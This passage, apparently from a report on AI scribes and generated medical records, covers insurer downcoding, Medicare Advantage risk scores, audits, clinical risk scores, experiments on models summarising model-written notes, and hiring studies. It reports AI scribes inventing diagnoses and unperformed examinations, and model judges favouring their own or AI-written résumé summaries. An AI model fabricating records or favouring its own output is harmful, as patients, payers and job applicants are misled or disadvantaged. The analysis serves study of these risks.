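Doctors can challenge the cuts, but Cigna requires them to fax the supporting records. According to Hardy, a cut usually costs a practice between $15 and $75, often less than the cost of an appeal, so many practices don't bother. A lack of appeals is therefore poor evidence that the cuts are right. Denial rates have a similar limitation, since they can hold steady even when the notes are wrong. The American Hospital Association says insurers often reverse their own cuts on appeal, but practices probably appeal their strongest cases, so the reversals may not be typical.

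A physician with at least five reduced claims can also seek an exemption from the programme by asking Cigna to review the records for some of them. If at least 80% of the reduced claims turn out to have been billed correctly, Cigna exempts the physician, subject to later checks. A physician for whom 75% of the reductions were wrong would stay in the programme and have to keep appealing.

The American Medical Association wanted Cigna to request records only from doctors whose coding differs greatly from their peers', and to lower a visit's billing level only after reading those records. It said reading every note would be wasteful for both sides.

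Some of the opposition has worked. Cigna paused its R49 policy in California after the state's medical association asked regulators whether it was legal. Several other plans have also paused, delayed or withdrawn policies, according to *Administrative AI* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute's account of the January meeting. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict the use of AI for downcoding.

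### When each system adjusts to the other

If Cigna reduces Frank's claim, his clinic could appeal. The clinic could also set its coding tool to list high blood pressure before a sore throat whenever a note mentions both. Its claims might then pass the insurer's filter, even when the doctor barely discussed blood pressure. The insurer might notice the pattern and add high blood pressure to its filter, and the clinic could adjust again. Each side would get better at predicting the other's software without learning more about what happened during the visits.

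This sequence is hypothetical, but doctors' groups already worry about parts of it. JUCM warns that urgent care centres may adapt their billing and documentation to an insurer's demands. AAOS, which represents orthopaedic surgeons, fears that doctors will try to avoid a cut by billing at too low a level.

An AI scribe and an insurer's automatic reductions can together produce the right total while getting many individual bills wrong. Suppose a doctor has 100 visits, of which 50 deserve level 4 and the rest level 3. With a scribe, the doctor bills 65 at level 4, including all 50 that deserve it. The insurer's software then lowers 15 of those 65 to level 3, but only 5 of the 15 were inflated and the other 10 deserved level 4. The insurer pays for 50 level 4 visits, which is the correct number, but 20 of the 100 bills are wrong. Patients who pay a percentage of the bill would pay too much for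 10 visits and too little for another 10.

Suppose a colleague with the same mix of patients types short notes and bills only 35 visits at level 4. The insurer has no reason to flag this doctor, who is already underpaid for 15 visits. If the insurer responds to the spread of scribes by cutting its rates for everyone, as economists interviewed by Trang expect, this doctor will lose even more. The Peterson Health Technology Institute warns that doctors without AI tools could face such losses, and says they are more likely to work in small, rural or independent practices.

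Comparing doctors with their peers also becomes less useful as scribes spread, because inflated bills no longer stand out.

An appeal can include the clinical note, but the note is often the AI-generated record itself. If the scribe wrote that Frank's doctor raised the dose, the appeal would probably succeed whether or not the doctor had done so. A recording of the visit could show what happened, and Trilliant argues that scribes make billing easier to audit because they leave a digital record of each visit. Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. But at the network Aslim and colleagues studied, Abridge keeps recordings and transcripts for only 30 days, so a later auditor would have to rely on the note.

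## Risk scores computed from diagnosis codes

In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, one diagnosis code can raise the payment for a patient in every month of the following year, while a visit code affects the price of a single appointment. The government pays each plan a monthly amount per member, whether or not the member sees a doctor, and adjusts it with a risk score. A score of 1.0 means the person's predicted spending equals the national average (MedPAC, 2026).

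Plans that enrol sicker people need more money to treat them. Until 2000, Medicare predicted costs from demographic facts such as age, which explained about 1% of the variation in people's spending, according to CMS's *Report to Congress* (2024). Plans attracted healthier members, and Medicare overpaid for them. Adding diagnoses improved the predictions but also gave plans a reason to record more diagnoses.

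### From codes to a score

CMS's software sorts about 74,000 ICD-10-CM codes into 266 groups of related conditions, called hierarchical condition categories (HCCs). Only 115 of these groups, containing about a tenth of the codes, affect payment. The model ignores coughs and sprained wrists because they do little to predict next year's costs, and osteoarthritis because doctors have too much discretion in coding it. Among related conditions, the model counts only the most severe, so a patient with codes for both a heart attack and unstable angina is scored only for the heart attack. Scores for unrelated conditions are added together.

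Each person's raw score is a demographic factor plus a factor for each condition group that raises the payment. Some combinations, such as diabetes with heart failure, add more to the score, and so does having five or more conditions that raise the payment. The plan's payment is its base rate multiplied by the score, after two adjustments to the score. For 2027, according to CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), the agency divides the raw score by 1.079 to keep the average in traditional Medicare at 1.0. It then reduces the result by 5.90% because private plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does. Together, these adjustments multiply the raw score by about 0.872.

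A diagnosis counts once, however many times doctors record it. CMS chose this rule so that plans couldn't earn more by repeating a code, but it also makes a single false entry enough for the diagnosis to count. If one of a patient's ten notes from the year wrongly lists diabetes and the other nine don't mention it, the model still treats the patient as diabetic.

### A false diabetes code

Walter, an invented patient, is 72, lives at home and has no condition that affects his risk score. At a check-up, his doctor says his blood sugar is a little high and they should test it again. The AI scribe writes "type 2 diabetes", the doctor signs the note, and the office reports the diabetes code on the claim. If the scribe had written "possible diabetes", outpatient coding rules would have barred the office from reporting that code.

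CMS (2023) published the factors that Medicare still uses. For someone like Walter, who qualifies by age and isn't on Medicaid, the demographic factor is 0.396 and the diabetes factor is 0.166. The table applies them to an illustrative base rate of $1,000 a month.

| What the codes show | Raw score | Adjusted score | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paying condition | 0.396 | 0.345 | $345 |
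| False type 2 diabetes | 0.562 | 0.490 | $490 |
| Real heart failure | 0.756 | 0.659 | $659 |
| Real heart failure and false diabetes | 1.034 | 0.902 | $902 |

The false code adds about $145 a month, or $1,740 a year, to a payment that should have been $345 a month. If Walter had heart failure, the same code would add over $240 a month, because the model adds an extra 0.112 to the risk score for the combination of the two conditions.

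Describing Walter's diabetes as more severe would not raise the diabetes factor any further, because the model's three diabetes groups, from uncomplicated to severe acute complications, all have the same factor of 0.166. This removes one incentive to exaggerate, but if a scribe records diabetes for someone who doesn't have it, the plan still receives the full 0.166.

The money also arrives long after the visit. Under CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information* (2026), payments from January 2027 use diagnoses from July 2025 to June 2026. In July 2027, CMS recalculates the scores from diagnoses made during 2026 and corrects the earlier payments. It settles the final amounts around June 2028. A false diagnosis from March 2026 could raise the payments for Walter throughout 2027. Unlike the London patient, Walter would probably not get a letter that prompted him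 to ask questions.

### A missing lung disease

The final scores for 2027 use only diagnoses from 2026, so a code, whether real or false, stops adding to payments after a year unless someone records it again. Someone has to document even a lifelong disease every year, whether or not it has changed.

Ruth, another invented patient, is 77 and has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease that makes breathing difficult. Her inhalers work well, so at her only visit of the year she mentions them briefly and spends the rest of the time on her knee. The scribe's note covers only the knee. With COPD coded, Ruth's raw score would be 0.465 for her age and sex plus 0.319 for the disease, and the plan would receive $684 a month. Without it, the plan receives $406. The omission costs the plan about $278 a month, or $3,340 over the year, although Ruth still needs the same treatment.

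HCC Buddy's *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent* (2026), an article for medical coders, argues that scribes are most likely to drop stable conditions that patients mention in passing, like Ruth's. This is plausible, but the article acknowledges that the studies it draws on, including the Davis pilot, did not measure coding.

At these rates, one missing case of COPD nearly cancels two false cases of diabetes. A scribe could make all three mistakes and barely change the plan's total, which is a reason not to judge a scribe by its effect on the average score.

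In practice the errors probably won't cancel out, because plans have better ways of finding missing diagnoses than false ones, and more reason to use them. HCC Buddy advises coders to compare each AI-drafted note with the conditions recorded for the patient last year, and to ask the doctor about any that the note omits. That check would find Ruth's COPD but wouldn't help with Walter, whose diabetes is new.

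HCC Buddy expects coders to catch invented diagnoses with the MEAT test, which requires evidence that the doctor monitored, evaluated, assessed or treated the condition. The test would work if the scribe had only added the word "diabetes" to a list, but a language model can invent the treatment along with the disease. The false summary in London listed medicines with their doses, and a coder applying the test to a similar note would probably accept the diagnosis.

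### Prompts for conditions that pay

Some scribes are also designed to influence what the doctor documents. According to DeepScribe's sales page *HCC Code Capture Intelligence for Value-Based Care*, the company's AI scribe shows the clinician relevant HCC codes before the visit and, during it, "prompts clinicians in real time if HCC coding requirements aren't fully met". Afterwards, it shows which parts of the MEAT test the clinician addressed for each code.

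DeepScribe advertises "improved" risk scores and a "higher recapture rate", meaning that clinicians document more of the previous year's conditions again, but its page gives no figures for either. The vendor also advertises "full reimbursement opportunities" to doctors' groups in value-based care, where a group's income can depend on its patients' predicted costs.

A prompt would help Ruth. Her doctor would see COPD on the screen, ask about her breathing and perhaps notice that she needs a new inhaler. The note would be more accurate and her care might be better, even if the software was meant to raise revenue.

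A prompt could make a temporary mistake in Walter's record permanent. At his next check-up, last year's false code might put diabetes on the list of conditions the doctor is prompted to address. The doctor, who has 15 minutes, might ask, "And the diabetes is under control?" Walter, who has never heard of the diagnosis, might say he feels fine. The scribe would then write up a real conversation about diabetes, and the new note would support the code better than the old one did. A recording might not reveal the mistake, since the doctor did discuss diabetes with him.

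Prompting clinicians to question a diagnosis that no test result supports would work against this, but DeepScribe doesn't list such a prompt among its benefits. Buyers could ask vendors how often their prompts lead clinicians to remove a condition and how often to add one.

### Do scribes raise risk scores?

There is little good evidence on how AI scribes affect risk scores. In March 2025, PHTI judged it too early to draw a conclusion about the accuracy of scribes' coding. The controlled studies of scribes and revenue measured visits and the billing for them, which can rise without any change in risk scores. No controlled study of scribes' effect on Medicare Advantage risk scores seems to have been published.

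Plans had a reputation for intensive coding well before AI scribes arrived. MedPAC (2026) estimates that Medicare will spend 14% more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare, a difference of $76 billion. Most of the difference comes from favourable selection, the tendency of plans to attract people who cost less than their scores predict. Coding intensity is the other main cause, but MedPAC's estimate does not separate out codes that came from AI.

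Comparing a clinic's scores before and after it bought a scribe wouldn't isolate the scribe's effect, because the scoring model changed over the same period. CMS began phasing in the current version in 2024, and TechTarget reports that the transition finished in 2026 and lowered many people's scores. About 20% fewer codes now count towards payment. A clinic's average score could therefore have fallen even as its scribe added diagnoses. A better study would compare clinics with and without scribes under the same version of the model.

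Scribes could also reduce payments to plans whose doctors don't use them. CMS sets the divisor, 1.079 for 2027, from the trend in traditional Medicare's scores. If scribes led doctors to record more diagnoses there too, the divisor would rise and lower every plan's adjusted scores. The 5.90% reduction also applies equally to plans with careful records and plans with inflated ones.

### What the federal audits compare

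CMS checks these codes mainly through risk adjustment data validation (RADV) audits. According to its instructions for the 2018 payment year, CMS selects a sample of a plan's members and looks for medical records that support the diagnoses the plan reported. CMS's *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Method* repeats that each diagnosis must be in the record as the result of a face-to-face visit and must follow the coding guidelines. If the record doesn't support the code, the plan may have to repay the money.

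The audit checks whether the code matches the record, not whether the patient has the condition. RACmonitor's *CMS Issues RADV Blueprint for Handling Flawed Documentation* gives an example of how closely reviewers follow the text. If a doctor writes "E10.65 Diabetes", the reviewer ignores the code, which means type 1 diabetes with high blood sugar, and codes from the word "diabetes" alone. The correct code is therefore E11.9, type 2 diabetes without complications.

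The result therefore depends on where the mistake is.

| The patient | The signed note | The reported code | Likely audit result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | No mention of diabetes | Diabetes | Fails, correctly |
| No diabetes | Falsely records diabetes | Diabetes | Passes |
| Has COPD | Omits COPD | COPD, carried over from last year | Fails, though the patient is ill |
| Has COPD | Omits COPD | None | No code to check |

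CMS's *Contract-Level 15 Risk Adjustment Data Validation Medical Record Reviewer Guidance* (2020) requires supporting records to be "clear and unambiguous". This requirement makes sense for a hurried doctor's handwriting, but a language model writes clear and unambiguous sentences whether or not they are true, so Walter's false entry might satisfy the reviewer more easily than an accurate note that his blood sugar was borderline.

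Pass rates therefore measure how well codes agree with notes. In a separate federal programme, for plans sold to individuals and small employers, reviewers validated 87% of sampled entries for diabetes with chronic complications in 2024 (8,521 of 9,815), but only 46% for a group of cancers that includes colorectal and kidney cancer, according to CMS. If scribes wrote every note and coding software took every code from those notes, the rates could approach 100% even if the diagnoses were no more accurate.

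The courts have also reduced what an audit can recover. A 2023 rule allowed CMS to extrapolate the error rate in its sample to the rest of a plan's members. If an audit finds false diabetes codes, each worth $1,740 a year, for 10 of 200 sampled members, the plan repays $17,400 without extrapolation. If the plan has 50,000 members and the sample is representative, extrapolation would raise this to about $4.35 million, before any allowance for sampling error.

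A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule on September 25, 2025, in a case brought by the insurer Humana, according to Mintz's *The RADV Odyssey* (2025). The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, and Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al v. Kennedy et al* notes that the audit method could let the government recover billions. In June 2026, Report on Medicare Compliance (2026) still expected CMS to extrapolate eventually, by winning the appeal or by writing a new rule that met the court's procedural objections.

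Even the rule that the judge struck down would not have covered Walter's case. In that rule, CMS (2023) restated that a code is not a valid basis for payment unless the medical record supports it, but Walter's note does support his code.

### Diagnoses that plans add later

Plans use the codes that doctors send them, but they also search old records for diagnoses that nobody coded and report these in chart review records. A chart review record is called linked if it identifies the visit that the diagnosis came from, and unlinked otherwise.

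Plans submitted 88.8 million unlinked records in 2023 for payment in 2024. CMS tried to match them to visits by patient, billing provider and date (within three days), but found no match for about 85%. Some of the unmatched diagnoses were surely real, but CMS couldn't tell which service had produced them.

For 2027 payments, CMS will exclude diagnoses from unlinked records of 2026 visits. It makes an exception for people who have switched to another company's plan, because the new plan may not be able to link their old records. The exclusion starts with the July recalculation, which will also correct the payments made since January. It doesn't apply to diagnoses from 2025, so it doesn't appear to affect 2026 payments.

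Some commenters wanted CMS to exclude linked chart reviews too, but these still count. A plan could use a language model to search a year of notes for missed conditions and report whatever it found, as long as each diagnosis was linked to a visit and met the other rules. If the model found "type 2 diabetes" in Walter's note, the plan could link it to a real visit. The new rule should stop payment for many diagnoses with no known visit behind them, but an AI scribe's mistakes normally come from real visits.

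CMS will also exclude diagnoses from telephone-only appointments, which it identifies by the billing modifier "93" or "FQ" rather than from the note. In one telephone consultation, Scribe C described a rash that nobody had examined. CMS would exclude diagnoses from that consultation if the clinic billed it with the right modifier. Without it, the invented examination would make the visit look as though it had taken place in person.

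### The same code in a clinical score

Diagnosis codes also feed scores that guide treatment. QRISK3, which GPs in England use, estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. It combines age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and other facts with a list of conditions, including type 2 diabetes. GP software can fill in many of these inputs from the patient's record. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the NHS, recommends offering statins, which lower cholesterol, to people who score 10% or more.

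Carol Dunn, the patient in Leeds with the false diabetes code, might have a true ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke of 5%. In QRISK3, diabetes multiplies the underlying rate of these events by an amount that depends on sex and age. If Carol's multiplier were 2.5, her calculated chance of avoiding both for ten years would fall from 0.95 to 0.95^2.5, or 0.88. Her score would rise from 5% to 12%, and the software might prompt her GP to offer a statin.

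The payment model adds the same $145 a month for Walter whether his other costs are slightly above or below average. A false code has a much less even effect when treatment depends on a risk threshold. If the code multiplies estimated risk by 2.5, it changes the recommendation only for people whose true risk is between about 4% and 10%. People below that range stay under the threshold, and people above it should be offered a statin anyway.

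A GP must talk to Carol before prescribing anything, a protection that Medicare's payment system lacks. The GP may remember that she was still waiting for a blood test, or Carol may ask why her risk is so high. But the GP can't tell from the percentage alone that a false diagnosis accounts for more than half of it.

A normal blood test would not by itself change Carol's score, because QRISK3 uses the diagnosis of diabetes and not the blood sugar result. Her score would stay at 12% until someone corrected the code.

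If Carol really had diabetes and the scribe had left it out, the software would underestimate her risk, calculating 5% when the true figure was 12%, and no prompt would appear for her GP to question.

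## An experiment in which language models read records written by language models

The eye screening extract, the hospital grouper and QRISK3 use codes, so they never receive the doubts that a doctor wrote in a note. A language model that reads the note does receive them, and hospitals already use such models to summarise patients' charts. Other models now write some of the notes in those charts. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how model-written notes affect the model that reads them.

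The experiment used 300 hospital admissions, one per patient, from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records that predates AI-written notes. Each patient's main illness was circulatory, respiratory or infectious, and each record had at least three findings that a clinician had hedged. A "reader" model received the notes from one admission in order and wrote the brief hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. The version written by the patient's own clinician served as the standard.

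The main reader was Gemma-4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The team repeated some or all of the tests with each of six other open-weight models. A "generator" model, usually Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the text that the team added to the records. In every test, the reader summarised two versions of the same record that differed in only one respect.

### Adding AI summaries to the record

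The first test concerned note bloat, the redundant text that builds up in a record. The generator summarised the notes written so far, and the team inserted these summaries among the originals until they made up between 5% and 50% of the record. To reach 25%, a 6,000-word record would need 2,000 words of summaries, or about ten short notes. The generator worked only from the original notes, so a mistake in one summary could not spread to the next.

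Extra text might confuse a reader no matter who wrote it. Liu and colleagues therefore made other versions of the records, adding the same amount of text in the same places. The added text was either copied from clinicians' earlier notes or boilerplate with no facts about the patient. They also had the generator rephrase the copied passages without changing the content. If AI wording was the problem, the rephrased passages should have done more harm than the copied ones.

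Rephrasing changed the reader's score by at most 0.07 percentage points on ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of one text's word sequence also appears in another. The AI summaries lowered the score by 0.28 to 0.92 points compared with the rephrased passages, and the loss grew as the team inserted more summaries. All seven readers did worse with AI summaries than with copied notes.

The harm was modest. A model acting as judge rated the reader's accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5, and its ratings were 0.47 points lower when AI summaries made up half the record than when copied snippets did. That difference is about half as large as the variation in one reader's output from one attempt to the next. At 10% of the record, AI summaries led to slightly higher accuracy ratings than rephrased passages did.

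Most of the change was in which facts the reader included. At a dose of 25%, it made about four more claims per summary than with copied notes, and the share of its claims supported by the clinician's version fell by 3.7 percentage points. The share contradicted by the clinician's version barely changed. Many of the extra claims may therefore have been true details that the clinician had thought unimportant. One possible explanation is that an AI summary repeats minor facts, which makes them look more important to the next model.

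### Adding a diagnosis that nobody had considered

The second test concerned overcalls. Liu and colleagues write that one might arise, for example, when a clinician notes that a cancer's return is "unlikely", only because the patient keeps asking about it, and a model takes this to mean that the doctors are actively considering it.

For each test, the team chose a condition that did not appear in the patient's record. The condition was either related to the patient's main diagnosis, meaning at least twice as common among patients with that diagnosis as among patients in general, or unrelated, meaning less than half as common. The generator then made two versions of a passage from a clinician's note, both in AI wording. It first rephrased the passage to make the control version. It then added the overcall to the rephrased passage, presenting the condition as an open possibility with words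 such as "suspected" or "cannot be excluded".

The propagation rate is the share of pairs in which the reader mentioned the condition after reading the version with the overcall, but not after reading the control. In symbols:

π = (1/N) × Σ mᵢ⁺ × (1 − mᵢ)

N is the number of pairs. For pair i, mᵢ⁺ is 1 if the summary of the record with the overcall mentions the condition as possible or confirmed, and 0 if it doesn't. The term mᵢ is defined the same way for the summary of the control. If the team adds "possible kidney failure" to a record and only that record's summary mentions it, the pair contributes 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. If both summaries mention it, the pair contributes 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, because the reader evidently would have mentioned it without the overcall.

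The main reader repeated 24.6% of related overcalls and 16.1% of unrelated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Rates for the other readers varied widely.

| Reader | Related overcalls repeated | Unrelated overcalls repeated | Accuracy rating on original records (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (main reader) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
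| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

The two most accurate readers repeated the most overcalls, and the least accurate repeated the fewest. A model that picks up more of a chart's true details may also pick up more of its false ones, so a hospital can't assume that a better summariser would solve the problem.

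How the generator wrote the overcalls also seemed to matter. When a different generator wrote them, the main reader repeated only 10.2% of the related ones and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. This generator typically added five or six words, while Qwen added 16. Overcalls of similar length were repeated at similar rates, which suggests that a reader would repeat speculation from a wordy scribe more often than from a brief one.

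Readers almost always kept the condition as a possibility, and none stated it as confirmed in more than 0.6% of pairs. The instructions probably helped, because they required readers to use only what was in the notes and to hedge whatever the notes hedged. A reader that wrote "possible kidney failure" was following those instructions, and the only clue to a mistake was that nothing else in the record supported the idea. Liu and colleagues report no matching rate for doubts that clinicians really had, so we can't tell from their figures whether the readers treated the false ones with any more scepticism.

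### Quality scores that did not move

The usual scores for a whole summary showed no detectable change when overcalls spread, so a hospital that tracked only these scores would not have noticed the problem. Across all the readers, Liu and colleagues made 70 comparisons of text similarity and of ratings for accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Only two showed a statistically clear difference, both tiny, and chance alone would produce three or four. This is unsurprising, since an overcall adds one phrase to a summary that may contain dozens of claims, and most of the summaries didn't repeat it.

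A clinician on the team then checked 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which summaries came from the altered records. The clinician agreed with the automatic evaluator about propagation in 22 of the pairs, so the count seems sound.

The clinician judged only 14 of the 24 overcalls to be genuine, meaning open possibilities that the record did not support, and considered most of the others reasonable for the patient. The team had checked that each condition was absent by searching for its official title and a list of synonyms, so the search could miss a condition that a doctor had recorded under another name. About 95% of the additions used the official title word for word, which clinicians seldom do.

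Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls spread, and the clinician thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Seven out of 14 is not a propagation rate, because the team chose equal numbers of pairs with and without propagation. Three of the ten doubtful overcalls spread, so the sample shows no sign that genuine ones spread less.

These rates also don't apply directly to hospitals today. The team planted an overcall in every altered record, and nobody knows how often scribes make overcalls in intensive care. The audits of deployed scribes counted errors in different kinds of notes. The team also ran every model on its own computers to comply with the database's terms, which ruled out the strongest commercial models.

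### How "possible" can become a code

A doctor who reads "possible pulmonary embolism" can check the chart and dismiss the diagnosis, but a coder has less freedom to do so. The readers in this experiment were writing part of a discharge summary, and under the CDC's guidelines a coder should ordinarily code a diagnosis that the doctor includes in the final diagnostic statement, such as a discharge summary. For an inpatient, this applies even if the diagnosis is only "possible", as with Elena's anaemia. The condition must also have affected the patient's care, but intensive-care patients have so many tests that a coder could often find one that meets this requirement.

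A language model may also do the coding. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on discharge summaries from a newer version of the same database, giving them tools to search the official codes and guidelines. Only 36% to 56% of the codes the models submitted matched those of professional coders. The professional codes were also imperfect, and sometimes included conditions that the note didn't mention. In a harder set of injury cases, the models had looked up most of their wrong codes before submitting them. Looking up a code can show that it exists and what it covers, but not that the patient has the condition.

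Suppose that 1,000 inpatient records each contain one unsupported possibility. At the main reader's lower rate, about 160 of these would reach the discharge summary. If coders or coding tools then coded half of those, the hospital would report about 80 false diagnoses, and none of the codes would include the word "possible". The 50% coding rate is made up, because nobody seems to have tested the whole chain from note to summary to code.

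### Rewriting the same text repeatedly

The readers in Liu and colleagues' experiment each wrote one summary, but a hospital record may be summarised several times. Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, point out that clinicians were already spreading errors by copy and paste, and expect AI to make this faster and harder to see. (Smith works for a documentation company.) They also give a hypothetical case in which facts are lost without anyone writing anything false. A woman of 34 who takes oral contraceptives develops a blood clot in her lung after a long flight. The AI-drafted emergency note contains only "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation", so a model that summarises the note can't mention the flight or the contraceptives.

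Liu, Soni and Nguyen measured this kind of loss in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026). They used three small models to rephrase notes from a collection of 4.6 million, then compared predictions from software trained on the original notes with predictions from software trained on the rephrased ones. Rephrasing made little difference to predictions of death, readmission or payment group, but it lowered performance in assigning diagnosis codes by 4% to 10%, on a measure that penalises both wrong and missed codes.

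The reason seems to be that the models kept the outline of a case and dropped its details. In a small sample, one model preserved only 31% of the facts in long notes. Rephrasing the notes in blocks of about 150 words kept many more details but led to more unsupported claims, because the model didn't have the rest of the note.

Liu, Soni and Nguyen then had a model rephrase its own output for five rounds. Readmission predictions held steady, while diagnosis coding gradually got worse but never collapsed. A hospital that judged its rewritten notes by readmission predictions would see no problem, even as the codes that determine its payments became less reliable. The test may also have understated the decline, because the team retrained the coding software on each new round of notes, and a tool trained on doctors' own notes might do worse.

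Outside medicine, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes a similar drift when models repeatedly translate a text. Longer chains of translations often distorted the text more, as did chains with more languages or models.

A single rewrite can also remove expressions of doubt. In *The Slop Paradox*, Ansari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, rewrite 450 chest X-ray reports. Its summaries for patient records left out 51.4% of the medical terms and, in the 94 reports that contained hedges, an average of 43.7% of the hedging language. Two other kinds of rewriting made the reports about four times as long but still lost 26% to 32% of the hedges.

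This seems to conflict with the finding that "possible" nearly always survived, but the two experiments counted different things. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci checked the wording of the overcalls that their readers repeated, and the main reader left out most overcalls. Ansari counted hedging words, which could disappear either because the model stated a possibility as fact or because it left the possibility out. Ansari's example is of the second kind, since "cannot exclude early pneumonia" became "no acute findings". The instructions also differed, as Ansari's prompt only asked for a summary, while the hospital readers were told to preserve every hedge.

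### Training on generated records

The readers' parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, stayed fixed throughout the hospital experiment. An overcall could affect the summary of the record that contained it, but no other patient's summary. If a clinician deleted the overcall, it would not appear in the next summary. Training, however, changes the parameters. A model trained on thousands of faulty notes may repeat their faults with patients whose records contain no errors, and correcting the notes afterwards won't change the model.

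He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, studied an extreme case of such training. They trained a model on real medical text and had it generate new text. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on only that output, and repeated the process for four generations. In one test with 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary of the generated reports fell from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample the team examined.

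Another test used a model that writes reports from chest X-rays. Each new generation was trained on real X-rays, but with reports written by the previous generation. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed a serious problem, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Some of the paper's figures conflict, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. In one place, detection of collapsed lungs falls from 82% to 30%, but in another, the final model reports a collapsed lung in 95% of all images.

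Two physicians also edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were fit for use. They had to change 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, and nearly 88% of the text from the last two generations. Even the first model evidently wrote poorly, so a stronger one might decline more slowly.

Real hospitals are unlikely to train a model only on its predecessor's output, because their records still contain text by doctors, and doctors correct some of the drafts. He and colleagues also tested mixtures of real and synthetic reports, and measured the final model's perplexity, or how badly it predicts a text, on real reports. Perplexity was 211.5 with no real reports in the training data, 8.2 with 25% real reports and 6.2 with 75%. A modest share of real reports therefore prevented most of the damage that perplexity measures, although the model trained on 25% still wrote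 with a tiny vocabulary. Filtering out poor synthetic reports helped somewhat, but adding more synthetic reports did not prevent the decline. A hospital can control the mixture only if it knows which of its notes are real, and many records lack that information.

Generated text can also improve training. When Liu, Soni and Nguyen added rephrased notes to the original ones, their coding software's score on very rare codes rose from 0.04 to 0.10 out of 1. That is still poor, but the software had very few examples to learn from. Each rephrased note was based on a real patient and kept the codes from the real record, whereas nothing tied the later text in He and colleagues' closed loop to a patient.

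### Models that choose between résumés

The hospital readers did no worse with AI wording than with a clinician's, but in hiring the author seems to matter much more. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people before language models were widespread. They had several models write a new executive summary, the short paragraph at the top, from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the person's, without seeing the rest of the résumé, and chose the stronger one.

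Xu and colleagues measured a bias of 67% to 82% in the larger models after adjusting for differences in length, tone and other features of the writing. The bias is the chance that a model chooses its own summary minus the chance that it chooses the person's. GPT-4o had a bias of 82%, so it would choose its own summary in about 91 of 100 evenly matched pairs. The smallest model showed no such preference.

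To estimate the effect on applicants, the team simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each run, a model shortlisted four of ten résumés, five candidates' originals and a version of each with a summary written by that model. The résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

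The models may simply have written better summaries. The human ones ranged from three words to 1,216, and a model working from the whole résumé could mention achievements that the applicant had left out of the summary. To check this, Xu and colleagues had models polish the applicants' own summaries instead of writing new ones. Most of the models still preferred their versions, though generally less strongly. The researchers also recruited 18 people to judge a sample of the pairs. The three models in this check tended to choose their own summary even when people preferred the applicant's.

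It is less clear that each model favours its own writing. When models compared their summaries with those of other models, the bias was weaker and inconsistent, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Measured against the human judgments, no model showed a statistically clear bias towards itself over another model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable preference for a model's own text in data from a different study, in which models had favoured text by models over text by people. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in four earlier papers to the judges' uncertainty about which answer was better. Even if models don't favour their own writing, a general preference for AI-written text would still hurt an applicant who wrote without AI help.

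Simple changes reduced the bias. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text lowered it from 82% to 61%, and letting two small models vote alongside GPT-4o lowered it to 30%.

### Why the author mattered for résumés but not for hospital notes

The difference probably comes from the models' tasks. The résumé judges chose between two descriptions of the same person based on presentation, so style could easily decide the result. The hospital readers had to extract facts and write them up again. A fact is equally usable whether a doctor wrote it tersely or a model wrote it smoothly, and Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci scored the output by how closely it matched a clinician's summary. Even when Qwen read its own inserted summaries in one test, they harmed its output about as much as they harmed the main reader's.

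The same hospital could use models for both kinds of task. A model that extracts diagnoses from notes resembles the hospital readers, so its errors should depend mainly on what the notes contain. An insurer's model that decides whether an appeal letter justifies a higher payment is closer to the résumé judges, and might favour a clinic that uses a model to write its letters over one whose doctors write their own.

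The hospital experiment also doesn't show which note a reading model would rely on if two notes conflicted, because Liu and colleagues never gave it contradictory notes from a doctor and a language model. A reading model that favors AI-written prose might rely on the AI-written note. The rephrasing test could not have revealed this, because the rephrased notes agreed with the originals.

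## What the law counts as an automated decision

Usually one organisation stores a generated record and another organisation's software acts on it, so each can argue that the other made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument about its credit scores, but in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision, even though it is a bank that refuses the loan.

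### The SCHUFA case

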